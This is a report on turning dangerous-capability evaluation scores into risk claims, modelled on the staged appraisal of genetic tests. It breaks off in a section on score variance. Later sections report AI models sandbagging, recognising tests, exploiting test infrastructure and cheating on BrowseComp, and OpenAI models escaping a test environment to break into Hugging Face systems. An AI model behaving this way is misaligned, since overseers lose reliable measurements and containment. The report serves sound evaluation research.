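# From evaluation score to real risk: the evidence needed behind a dangerous capability claim

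## How genetic tests are appraised in stages, and what each stage asks of an AI test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI developers and governments run these evaluations to find out which models need restrictions. Some of the evaluations are benchmarks, which testers use to compare models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as a source of evidence for governance about both what a system can do and the risks it poses.

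A high score on virology questions does not by itself show that a model is dangerous, or that its developer should restrict it. The answers may have been in the model's training data. Or the capability may be real but make little difference, because the people who would misuse it lack materials or could have found the same help in a library. A restriction may also fail to stop them, or do more harm than it prevents. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that the problem starts earlier, because testers treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark they are using.

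Medicine has faced much the same problem with genetic tests. A laboratory can read a stretch of someone's DNA very accurately, but the reading may not predict illness, and even if it does, knowing it may not make anyone healthier. In the early 2000s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a procedure that assesses a test's accuracy, predictive value and health benefit separately.

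### The 44 questions of ACCE

The procedure is called ACCE after its four components: analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and the associated ethical, legal and social implications. The CDC supported it from 2000 to 2004. It was the first publicly available process for judging the evidence on new genetic tests, according to the US National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017).

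Reviewers work through 44 questions. The first seven cover only the disorder and the setting, including "What is the clinical setting in which the test is to be performed?", and the evaluation can't start until both are clear. *Introduction to ACCE*, the CDC's own description, gives the example of classic cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening. The setting matters because a test can perform differently in patients who already have symptoms and in healthy people, so an accuracy figure means little until reviewers know which group it applies to.

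The next ten questions cover analytic validity, which is whether the test measures the gene variant accurately. One is "How often is the test positive when a mutation is present?" Others cover repeat measurements on the same specimen, agreement between laboratories, and how often the test gives no usable result. Eight more questions cover clinical validity, which is whether the variant predicts the disease. The first is "How often is the test positive when the disorder is present?" The wording is similar to the earlier question about mutations, but the evidence needed is completely different. A laboratory can answer the question about mutations by testing known samples, whereas answering the one about the disorder requires studying patients and often takes years.

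Sixteen questions cover clinical utility, which is whether testing improves health. That is nearly as many as cover the two kinds of validity together. The central question is "Is there an effective remedy, acceptable action, or other measurable benefit?" Others deal with pilot trials, costs, staff and long-term monitoring. The last three questions on the list concern stigma and privacy, the law, and whether safeguards are in place and effective.

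Pitini, Baccolini and colleagues (2021), in *Time to Align*, counted 30 frameworks for appraising genetic tests and found that most were based on ACCE. They would rather reviewers used general health technology assessment, an approach meant for all medical technologies, than a new framework. They argue that health technology assessment deals more systematically with costs and with how a testing service is organised, but that ACCE examines the test itself more closely.

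### A chain of evidence

ACCE organizes the evidence for reviewers but has no rule for reaching a verdict. A later CDC initiative, Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP), set up an independent panel that issued recommendations. *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative* (Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) explains how the panel worked.

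The panel first asked what matters most to a patient, which is whether using the test leads to a better outcome. Sometimes a single body of research can answer this directly. For example, a trial could assign some patients to testing and others to ordinary care, then compare their health. The National Academies point out that reviewers can skip all other evidence when they have good evidence of this kind. For genetic tests, it hardly ever exists. The panel therefore linked separate bodies of research into what it called a chain of evidence. One shows that laboratories measure the variant correctly, another that the variant is associated with the disease, and another that doctors who know the result treat patients differently and that the patients benefit.

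The panel's first recommendation concerned genetic testing for adults with depression before a doctor prescribes a common type of antidepressant. The test detects variants in genes that affect how the body breaks down drugs. A trial could show directly whether tested patients recover better than untested ones. Without a trial, a reviewer has to ask whether the laboratory reads those genes correctly, whether the variants predict how a patient responds to the drug, and whether doctors who have the result choose better prescriptions.

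The panel graded the evidence for each link as convincing, adequate or inadequate, and strong evidence for one link did not make up for weak evidence for another. Teutsch and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a test that identifies people at risk of a serious reaction to a drug. Its analytic and clinical validity are both well established, but the verdict is "insufficient evidence" because doctors already spot and treat the reaction in routine care, and nobody has studied whether testing adds anything to that.

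Many medical reviewers skipped analytic validity, assuming that a study of disease prediction would reveal any laboratory error. EGAPP reviewed it separately because the technology was complex and changing fast, few validation data existed, and a disappointing prediction might come from a fixable measurement fault. These reasons also apply to AI benchmarks. So does the panel's caution about early studies, which often compare people known to have a disorder with people known not to have it. Such a comparison is a fair proof of concept, but the panel did not accept it as enough for clinical use because it leaves out the range of ordinary cases in between.

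### What a positive result is worth

Validity is measured by a few proportions, defined here using the example of hereditary haemochromatosis. In this condition, the body absorbs too much iron and deposits it in the liver, joints and other organs, which at worst leads to cirrhosis or liver cancer. Most patients have inherited two copies of C282Y, a variant of the *HFE* gene. Geneticists call people with two copies homozygotes. *Population Screening for Hereditary Haemochromatosis* (Delatycki and Allen, 2024) reports that about 1 in 200 northern Europeans is a homozygote.

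The CDC's *ACCE Review of HHC/Adult General Population* (2003), which applied the 44 questions to this disorder, sorts people into four groups:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests positive** | A | B |
| **Tests negative** | C | D |

From these groups come the terms:

- Sensitivity is A / (A + C), the share of people with the condition who test positive.
- Specificity is D / (B + D), the share of people without it who test negative.
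- The base rate is (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), or how common the condition is in the group before anyone runs a test.
- Positive predictive value is A / (A + B), the share of positive results that are true positives.

"The condition" means the genotype (the pair of variants a person actually carries) for analytic validity, and the disease for clinical validity. Penetrance is the share of people with the genotype who develop the disease. If a DNA test made no laboratory errors, its positive predictive value for the disease would equal the penetrance.

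Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *t* and base rate *p*, it equals

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 people, of whom 40 are C282Y homozygotes. *Association of HFE genotypes with hemochromatosis-related phenotypes in the All of Us* (Rao, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2025) found this rate, 0.4%, among non-Hispanic White Americans. The CDC review puts analytic sensitivity at 98.4%, so the laboratory detects 39 of the 40. If specificity is 99.8%, it also wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 9,960 people, or about 20. So despite the low false positive rate, only 39 of the 59 positive results (66%) are correct.

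In Ireland, where up to 1% of people are homozygotes, the same laboratory would produce about 98 correct positives and 20 false ones, and the predictive value would rise to 83%. In a clinic full of patients with iron overload, most of them homozygotes, there would be almost no false positives. Because the same test's predictive value depends on where it is used, ACCE reviewers settle the setting first, and one of their questions on analytic validity is about confirmatory testing.

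### An accurate test with an uncertain benefit

Haemochromatosis also shows how a test's results can differ from one stage to the next. The CDC reviewers looked at screening the general adult population with the DNA test, followed by iron measurements for anyone who tested positive.

The evidence for the laboratory stage is strong. Sensitivity is high, and when Rao and colleagues compared two methods of reading the same people's DNA, the C282Y results matched in 99.9% of instances. Errors still occur with particular kits. *A Simple RFLP-Based Method for HFE Gene Multiplex Amplification* reports that at least one laboratory in a 2019 European quality survey misclassified a different *HFE* variant, H63D, because a harmless neighbouring variant interfered with the kit's chemistry. An accuracy figure therefore applies to one kit reading one variant and should not be extended to genetic testing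 in general.

To estimate clinical sensitivity, the CDC reviewers found ten US studies that measured the proportion of patients with iron overload who were C282Y homozygotes. The proportion ranged from 32% to 91%. Much of that spread came from loose definitions of the disease. For example, two studies had not ruled out other causes of excess iron. After the reviewers dropped the unsuitable studies and applied a stricter definition where they could, the four that remained gave a combined figure of 87%. This figure applies only to non-Hispanic White patients. The few small studies of Hispanic, Black and Asian patients included 43 people in all, and none were homozygotes.

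So most of the White patients were homozygotes. It does not follow that most homozygotes become patients, and here the reviewers of 2003 could only report that penetrance was well below 100%. Much better figures now exist. Lucas, Atkins and colleagues (2024), in *HFE genotypes, haemochromatosis diagnosis and clinical outcomes at age 80 years*, followed 451,270 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, for an average of 13.3 years. Among them were 1,298 men and 1,604 women with two copies of C282Y. By age 80, an estimated 56.4% of these men and 40.5% of these women would have a diagnosis of haemochromatosis. Serious illness was a good deal rarer:

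| Estimated share affected by age 80 | Men, two copies | Men, no *HFE* variant | Women, two copies | Women, no *HFE* variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any liver disease | 20.3% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Liver fibrosis or cirrhosis | 7.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Liver cancer | 5.5% | 0.8% | no significant excess | |
| Joint replacement | 27.9% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| Death | 33.1% | 25.4% | no significant excess | |

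Penetrance depends on which outcome is counted. In men it is 56% for a diagnosis, 20% for liver disease and under 6% for liver cancer. The gene accounts for only part of each figure. Of the 20 in 100 homozygous men who have liver disease, about 8 would be expected to have it anyway, based on the rate in men without the variants.

Some of these estimates may well be too low. The volunteers were somewhat healthier than the general population, and most outcomes came from hospital records, which miss what family doctors treat. A condition is also diagnosed only if a doctor looks for it. In the American data of Rao and colleagues, only 22.6% of male and 15.6% of female homozygotes had a diagnosis of haemochromatosis in their records. Of 71 homozygotes with signs of liver disease, 37 had no such diagnosis.

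Estimates have also risen over the years. Lucas and colleagues recall that Beutler's group found negligible symptoms in 152 homozygotes at Californian clinics, but had left out patients who already had a diagnosis. Part of the rise comes from following people to older ages. In UK Biobank, about two thirds of the liver disease in homozygous men, and four fifths of the deaths, came after age 65, so a study that stops at 60 misses most of the harm. *Genetic and lifestyle modifiers of haemochromatosis-related clinical outcomes in HFE C282Y homozygotes* found more severe illness among homozygous men whose other genes also disposed them to high iron levels.

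The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers, has declined to recommend screening every adult for haemochromatosis. Its *Haemochromatosis* page, based on a review of March 2021, gives low penetrance as part of the reason, since screening would identify people who may never have symptoms. The rest of the reason concerns utility. In *Screening for hereditary haemochromatosis in adults*, Stinton, Fraser and colleagues (2021) searched for studies of the benefits of screening and found none that qualified, nor any controlled trial comparing early with late treatment. The closest evidence was a later analysis of a trial in which doctors removed iron from homozygotes' blood. Fatigue eased both in people who had symptoms at the start and in people who had none, with no significant difference between the groups. That is weak evidence for a national programme whose main purpose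 would be to prevent liver disease. The government took the same position as the UK NSC in the House of Commons in June 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Haemochromatosis Screening*, 2025).

Delatycki and Allen think this is far too cautious. Treatment is mainly drawing blood at intervals, which is cheap, and blood services can generally use the blood. Most economic analyses find that screening saves money, and studies of people who learned their genotype through screening found little psychological harm. They consider the benefit of keeping iron below dangerous levels indisputable, but they could not name a country that screens routinely.

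Both sides accept that removing iron helps people who have far too much of it. They disagree about whether a screening programme would find people early enough, and persuade enough of them to accept treatment, to leave the population healthier than ordinary care does. Delatycki and Allen infer their answer from a chain of indirect evidence, and the committee wants the last link in that chain tested. The 2024 figures help the case for screening only at the penetrance stage, because participants in UK Biobank never learned their genotypes and so nobody acted on them. Of 31 homozygous men who developed liver cancer, 17 had no haemochromatosis diagnosis when they joined, which is a strong reason to find out whether screening would have caught such cases in time. Lucas and colleagues therefore call for trials of screening rather than a programme.

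### The same stages for an AI model

The table below applies these stages to AI. The analogy is this report's own and does not come from ACCE, EGAPP or any published framework for AI evaluation. The most similar work is in medical AI. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) calls for evidence first from the data used in development, then from the setting where doctors will use the system, and finally from prospective validation under actual clinical conditions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues for judging generative AI by its real-world utility, and proposes comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together.

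In ACCE, "utility" means the good that comes from running the test and acting on the result. The word can mislead when applied to AI, because a medical AI system's utility is the help it gives. For a dangerous capability, measuring a model's help in the same way shows how much it would help an attacker, which is evidence about harm.

| Stage for a genetic test | Counterpart for an AI model | Evidence that would count |
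|---|---|---|
| Disorder and setting | The claim: which model, in whose hands, could lead to which harm | A statement, written before testing, that names the model version, its tools and safeguards, the kind of actor and the harm |
| Analytic validity: the test measures the variant accurately | Measurement validity: the score tracks the capability it is meant to measure, and repeats | Agreement between repeat runs and between independent testers; similar scores on reworded or unpublished tasks; a serious effort to get the model's best performance |
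| Clinical validity: the variant predicts the disease | Predictive validity: the measured capability predicts harm outside the test | Trials of people working with and without the model; estimates of how many would attempt the harm and where they would fail; records of real incidents |
| Clinical utility: testing improves health | Utility of acting: decisions based on the result reduce harm by more than they cost | Attempts by skilled testers to get past the safeguards; comparisons of misuse with and without a restriction; a count of legitimate users turned away |
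| Ethical, legal and social implications | Effects on people who had no part in the decision | Findings on who loses access, what account checks do to privacy, and whether publishing the test spreads dangerous knowledge |

In the predictive row, the counterpart of penetrance is how often people who gain a capability go on to cause the harm that the testers fear. The *HFE* figures show why testers shouldn't guess this rate from how well they can measure the capability. Laboratories detect C282Y almost perfectly, yet the associated risk of liver cancer in men is still about 1 in 18. An AI test also needs a comparison group, like the men without the variants. Some people could do the dangerous task with a search engine and a textbook, so testers should attribute to the model only the additional success it makes possible, which AI researchers call uplift. Calculating a predictive value for an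 AI test would also require a base rate of attackers, who are harder to count than people with a particular genotype.

The utility row is the easiest to forget, because a frightening score seems reason enough to act. The National Academies review a framework by Frueh and Quinn that splits this stage into more direct questions, including whether we can act on the information and whether we will. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw access after release, so it has few options if a worrying result arrives a month later. *Introduction to ACCE* notes that testing may not be warranted where no intervention exists. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before release, while the developer can still keep the parameters private.

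## Writing down the claim before testing it

ACCE reviewers cannot judge a genetic test until they know which disorder it is for and who will take it. "This model is dangerous in biology" leaves out the equivalent facts. One person might check it with a virology quiz and another with a laboratory trial, and anyone who disliked the result could reply that they had tested the wrong thing. For evidence to support or refute a claim, the writer has to name six things:

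- the capability
- the actor, who may be a novice, a trained scientist, a criminal group or the model itself
- the harm pathway, which is the sequence of steps by which that actor would turn the capability into harm
- the comparison, such as the internet alone or the models people can already use
- the safeguards the claim assumes, such as filters or account checks
- the decision that depends on the result

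### Starting from the decision

Starting with the decision is easiest because it narrows everything else. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official worries that the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, and cares only about the coming year, one jurisdiction, and developers who already work for the infrastructure's operators.

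Each of these choices narrows the test. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to model an attack on one. Insiders can already program and know the site, so testing whether the model can teach them programming or research the target from outside would add little. They probably lack the skill to move from one machine on the network to more important ones (lateral movement), so that is the capability to test. One possible threshold is doing it without triggering standard security software.

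Gekker and colleagues want any such threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and to have a justified link to the harm. They also want experts who see the results to agree on whether the model has crossed it. Arguments about what the threshold means should happen while the test is being designed, because once the results arrive, a developer with a finished model to sell has an interest in concluding that the model hasn't crossed it.

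The actor matters because actors start with different capabilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as partway up a ladder towards a harmful outcome, with the model adding rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear programme might need only the explanation. The pathway also matters, because a better written protocol is only one step towards a virus. In a 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, AI had no significant effect on completing several steps in a row.

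### One score, several claims

Even with the blanks filled in, a claim can go well beyond what the test supports. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on what someone concludes from a test as well as on the test itself. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, that is decent evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which the problems barely test.

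The procedure starts by identifying what the claim is about. This may be a criterion, which is directly measurable, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions, or a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. The writer then checks whether the test measured that same thing. If not, the writer has to say whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct. The bigger the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs.

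They sort that evidence into five kinds of validity. The last column applies each one to a virology quiz offered as proof that a model could help novices grow a dangerous virus.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the virology quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant material? | Do the questions cover all the laboratory work, or only the parts that suit a quiz? |
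| Criterion | Does the score agree with an established measure, or predict a later outcome? | Do higher-scoring models help people more in a laboratory? |
| Construct | Does the test capture the abstract ability and nothing else? | Does the score reflect troubleshooting skill, or memory of published papers? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the model do as well with a beginner's vague questions? |
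| Consequential | What happens when people use the test? | Would a cut-off on the score shut out legitimate virologists? |

Salaudeen and colleagues classify predictive validity as a type of criterion validity, in which the later outcome that a score predicts can be anything, including another exam score. For a dangerous capability, the outcome has to be harm outside the test.

Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and score much better on them than non-experts, so a high score reasonably supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this type. It gives less support to claims about specialised science in general, and very little to claims about reasoning beyond current human specialisms. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by some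 of the same researchers, warns that people often use GPQA to support such inflated claims. A score that poorly supports a broad claim shouldn't be discarded, because it may still be good evidence for a narrower one.

### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold is the level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or other action. It can be a claim about a score, about uplift or about harm, and each needs different evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all three. The "High" level in biology is a claim about uplift, because a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A separate column lists the harm that OpenAI infers from this uplift, which is more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups. The scores are "indicative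 thresholds", which are results on automated tests that OpenAI has decided in advance will mean a model may have reached the level.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, also defines its biological thresholds in terms of uplift. The lower threshold covers uplift to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one covers uplift to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. For that team, the model would replace specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic (2026) reworded the higher threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

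| Threshold | Actor | Comparison | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Novice with relevant basic training | Tools available in 2021 | Uplift in making known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Expert, or the model connected to laboratory equipment | None stated | Uplift towards a new threat, or the model doing all the work |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | None named | None stated | Capability: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities |
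| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model, with tools | None stated | Capability: breaks into many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | Uplift in obtaining and using chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-funded team | For example, the best models of 2023 | Uplift: replaces scarce specialists |

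None of these thresholds is a score, so a test result alone cannot show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies on written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole report.

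The cyber wording in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not specify who gains the capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that version, points out that the High level requires "automating", although a model might help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fixes the omission, because its middle cyber tier uses similar wording but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations".

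The same document is OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and also covers a Californian law. It treats a model as a systemic risk if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone claiming that a model "could cause severe harm" therefore needs to say whose definition they are using. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. EU law gives scores a more direct role. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

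A developer may also make a weaker claim than the one its threshold describes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical cyber level. Although OpenAI was reporting a lack of evidence rather than a confirmed capability, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

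### Compared with what?

OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 shows how much AI has added since then. Another option is to measure marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond the tools an actor already has, including other models. CSIS recommends this and notes that NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar approach in its misuse guidelines.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the internet alone, and five open-weight models then come out one after another, each adding two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, because its model adds only two points to what was already possible. But together, the five models have raised the chance from 2% to 12%.

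I would not conclude that marginal risk is the wrong comparison.

It is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish one more open-weight model, since withholding the model would not remove rival models from anyone's computer. The rise from 2% to 12% matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on defences against biological attack. OpenAI allows for both. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

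### How Reflection limits its claims about Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses marginal risk throughout. It rates the risk from Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. This rating means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or widen the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

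A model can get that rating even with alarming scores if other models' scores are alarming too. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of questions correctly, the highest score of 13 models. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. But four other models scored within one percentage point of Beam, so the marginal difference was tiny.

Reflection states the limits of each of its tests. It says that knowledge scores do not show whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work, and that success at designing DNA fragments on a computer does not show that a supplier would accept the order. It tested cyber offence with 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert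 one. Reflection calls strong performance on these challenges "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift, because the challenges lack active defenders and hardened real-world targets.

If a model must succeed on the test to have the dangerous capability, a poor result should count as reassurance, but only if the testers got the model's best performance. Reflection says that better supporting software could raise Beam's score materially, but argues that the drop in performance between medium and hard challenges is too large for this to change the overall picture.

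The company is less careful with its biology trial. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But nobody worked without a model, so the trial could not measure uplift compared with using the internet alone, and ten people per group is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The results support the narrower claim that Beam users in this sample did no better than Kimi users.

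### Two completed claim sheets

The sheets below are for imaginary models that a company offers online. The numbers are illustrative, but a real sheet would need its own numbers before testing began.

| | Biology claim | Cyber claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Whether to release the model without a biology filter | Whether to sell to all customers or only to verified security teams |
| **Capability** | Troubleshooting the laboratory work needed to grow a known virus | Moving through a company network without standard security software noticing |
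| **Actor** | One person with a science degree and no virology experience | A criminal group with programmers but no intrusion specialist |
| **Harm pathway** | Choose a virus, obtain it, grow it, prepare it, release it; the claim covers only growing it | Buy a stolen password, move through the network, lock the files, demand a ransom; the claim covers only movement |
| **Comparison** | Internet and textbooks, without AI | The group's usual tools plus the best open-weight model |
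| **Safeguards assumed** | None, because the decision is whether to add a filter | None in the first test; account checks and misuse filters in a second |
| **Evidence** | Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the procedure, with or without the model | Programmers attack a simulated, defended network, with or without the model |
| **Supports the claim** | The 95% confidence interval for the gain in success lies wholly above 10 percentage points | The interval lies wholly above 20 points |
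| **Refutes the claim** | The interval lies wholly below 10 points | The interval lies wholly below 20 points |

If the interval includes the cut-off, the trial has not settled the claim. Trial size matters because larger trials give narrower intervals. If 5% of novices succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point gain.

Most of the sheet changes if the actor is different. A trained virologist already knows how to grow viruses, so a trial with beginners would provide almost no evidence about the help such a person might get. Testers would need harder tasks, such as designing something new, and a comparison group with access to colleagues and a working laboratory. They would also struggle to recruit 150 suitable specialists, so they would probably have to combine a smaller study with expert judgement.

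If the actor in the cyber case is the model itself, testers no longer need human participants and can repeat the attack many times on a simulated network. Reflection's 50 challenges involved no human, so they are weaker evidence of what a criminal group could do by correcting Beam's mistakes. The relevant safeguards also change. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Account checks on customers could not have prevented that, so a sheet for this actor would have to list network isolation and monitoring instead.

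## Checking that the score measures the capability reliably

Once the claim is written down, testers can check whether their test measures the capability named in the claim. A genetics laboratory checks its tests by running samples whose genotype it already knows. AI testers can't do this, because nobody can give them a model with a known amount of hacking skill, so they have to look separately for each way a score can go wrong.

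A score may be too low because the testers didn't get the model's best work, or because the model refused or held back. It may be too high because the model had seen the answers, took a shortcut or cheated. Even without these faults, the score may vary between runs or graders, or cover only part of the capability.

### Scores that are too low

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or extra training. Testers who do too little of it can miss most of a capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on puzzles that most people find easy, and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the strictest measure with reasoning off and 44.7% with reasoning set to high.

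If a score is still rising when testers stop adding compute, they have probably stopped too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models a larger token budget and repeated chances to resubmit. It still calls its results a conservative lower bound, partly because it tried only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without details of how testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

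Refusals also lower scores because they count as failures, but the capability is still there for anyone who gets past them. Even on harmless puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which cut its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them. Testers should count refusals separately and, if the claim assumes no safeguards, test a version without any.

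Some benchmarks make it impossible to tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. One of them, AgentHarm, rates a model as safer the less of a harmful task it completes. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models, but it was also one of the weakest, scoring 30.4% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. AgentHarm's main score leaves out whether a model refused, so it cannot show whether Llama was unwilling or unable to do the tasks.

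A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would first have to recognise them.

### Whether models recognise tests

Models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The questions that best revealed this ability differed between models, so a fixed set of questions understated what some of them could detect.

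Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Other researchers look for suspicion in the reasoning that models write down, which gives a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found such suspicion in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange, but in only 6% of those where the model kept acting and seeing the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

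It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the other episodes. But an obviously staged hazard might cause both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model wrote that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

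Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. It makes a low score less reassuring, because testers can no longer assume that the model mistook the test for real work, but it does not show that models commonly hide dangerous capabilities. Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily models can recognise each test alongside its results.

### Scores that are too high

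Leaked answers are the best-known cause of inflated scores. Models train on huge amounts of internet text, which may unintentionally include benchmark questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. This contamination shows up as a fall in scores on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues point to on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Keeping questions private helps. Kelly and colleagues, for example, have published only 112 of their 544 puzzles.

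Models can also answer correctly without using the capability being tested. In a multiple-choice test, the options limit the possible answers and may contain clues. OpenAI rewrote one test of laboratory protocols with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will measure chemical, biological and cyber risks inaccurately, but doesn't test this directly.

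Testers can expose some shortcuts by changing a detail in a well-known puzzle. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of answering the question as written. If they had used the original riddles, answers recalled from memory would have looked like reasoning.

Cheating is harder to spot from the score alone, so someone has to read the transcripts to find it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by the evaluator METR in which models exploited the test's infrastructure, or test cases they could see, instead of doing the task. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that worked out it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and used this to get around the measurement. The model cheated using the same reasoning ability that the benchmark was meant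 to measure, so the cheating was a sign of capability even though the score no longer measured that ability properly.

A flawed scoring rule can reward a model that has done nothing at all. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a study in which agents that took no action passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

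F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. The program beat five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. If 90% of the records were unsafe, its F1 would be 0.947. Testers can catch this fault with little effort by scoring a constant answer and a do-nothing agent on every benchmark before they test a model.

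### How much a score can vary by chance

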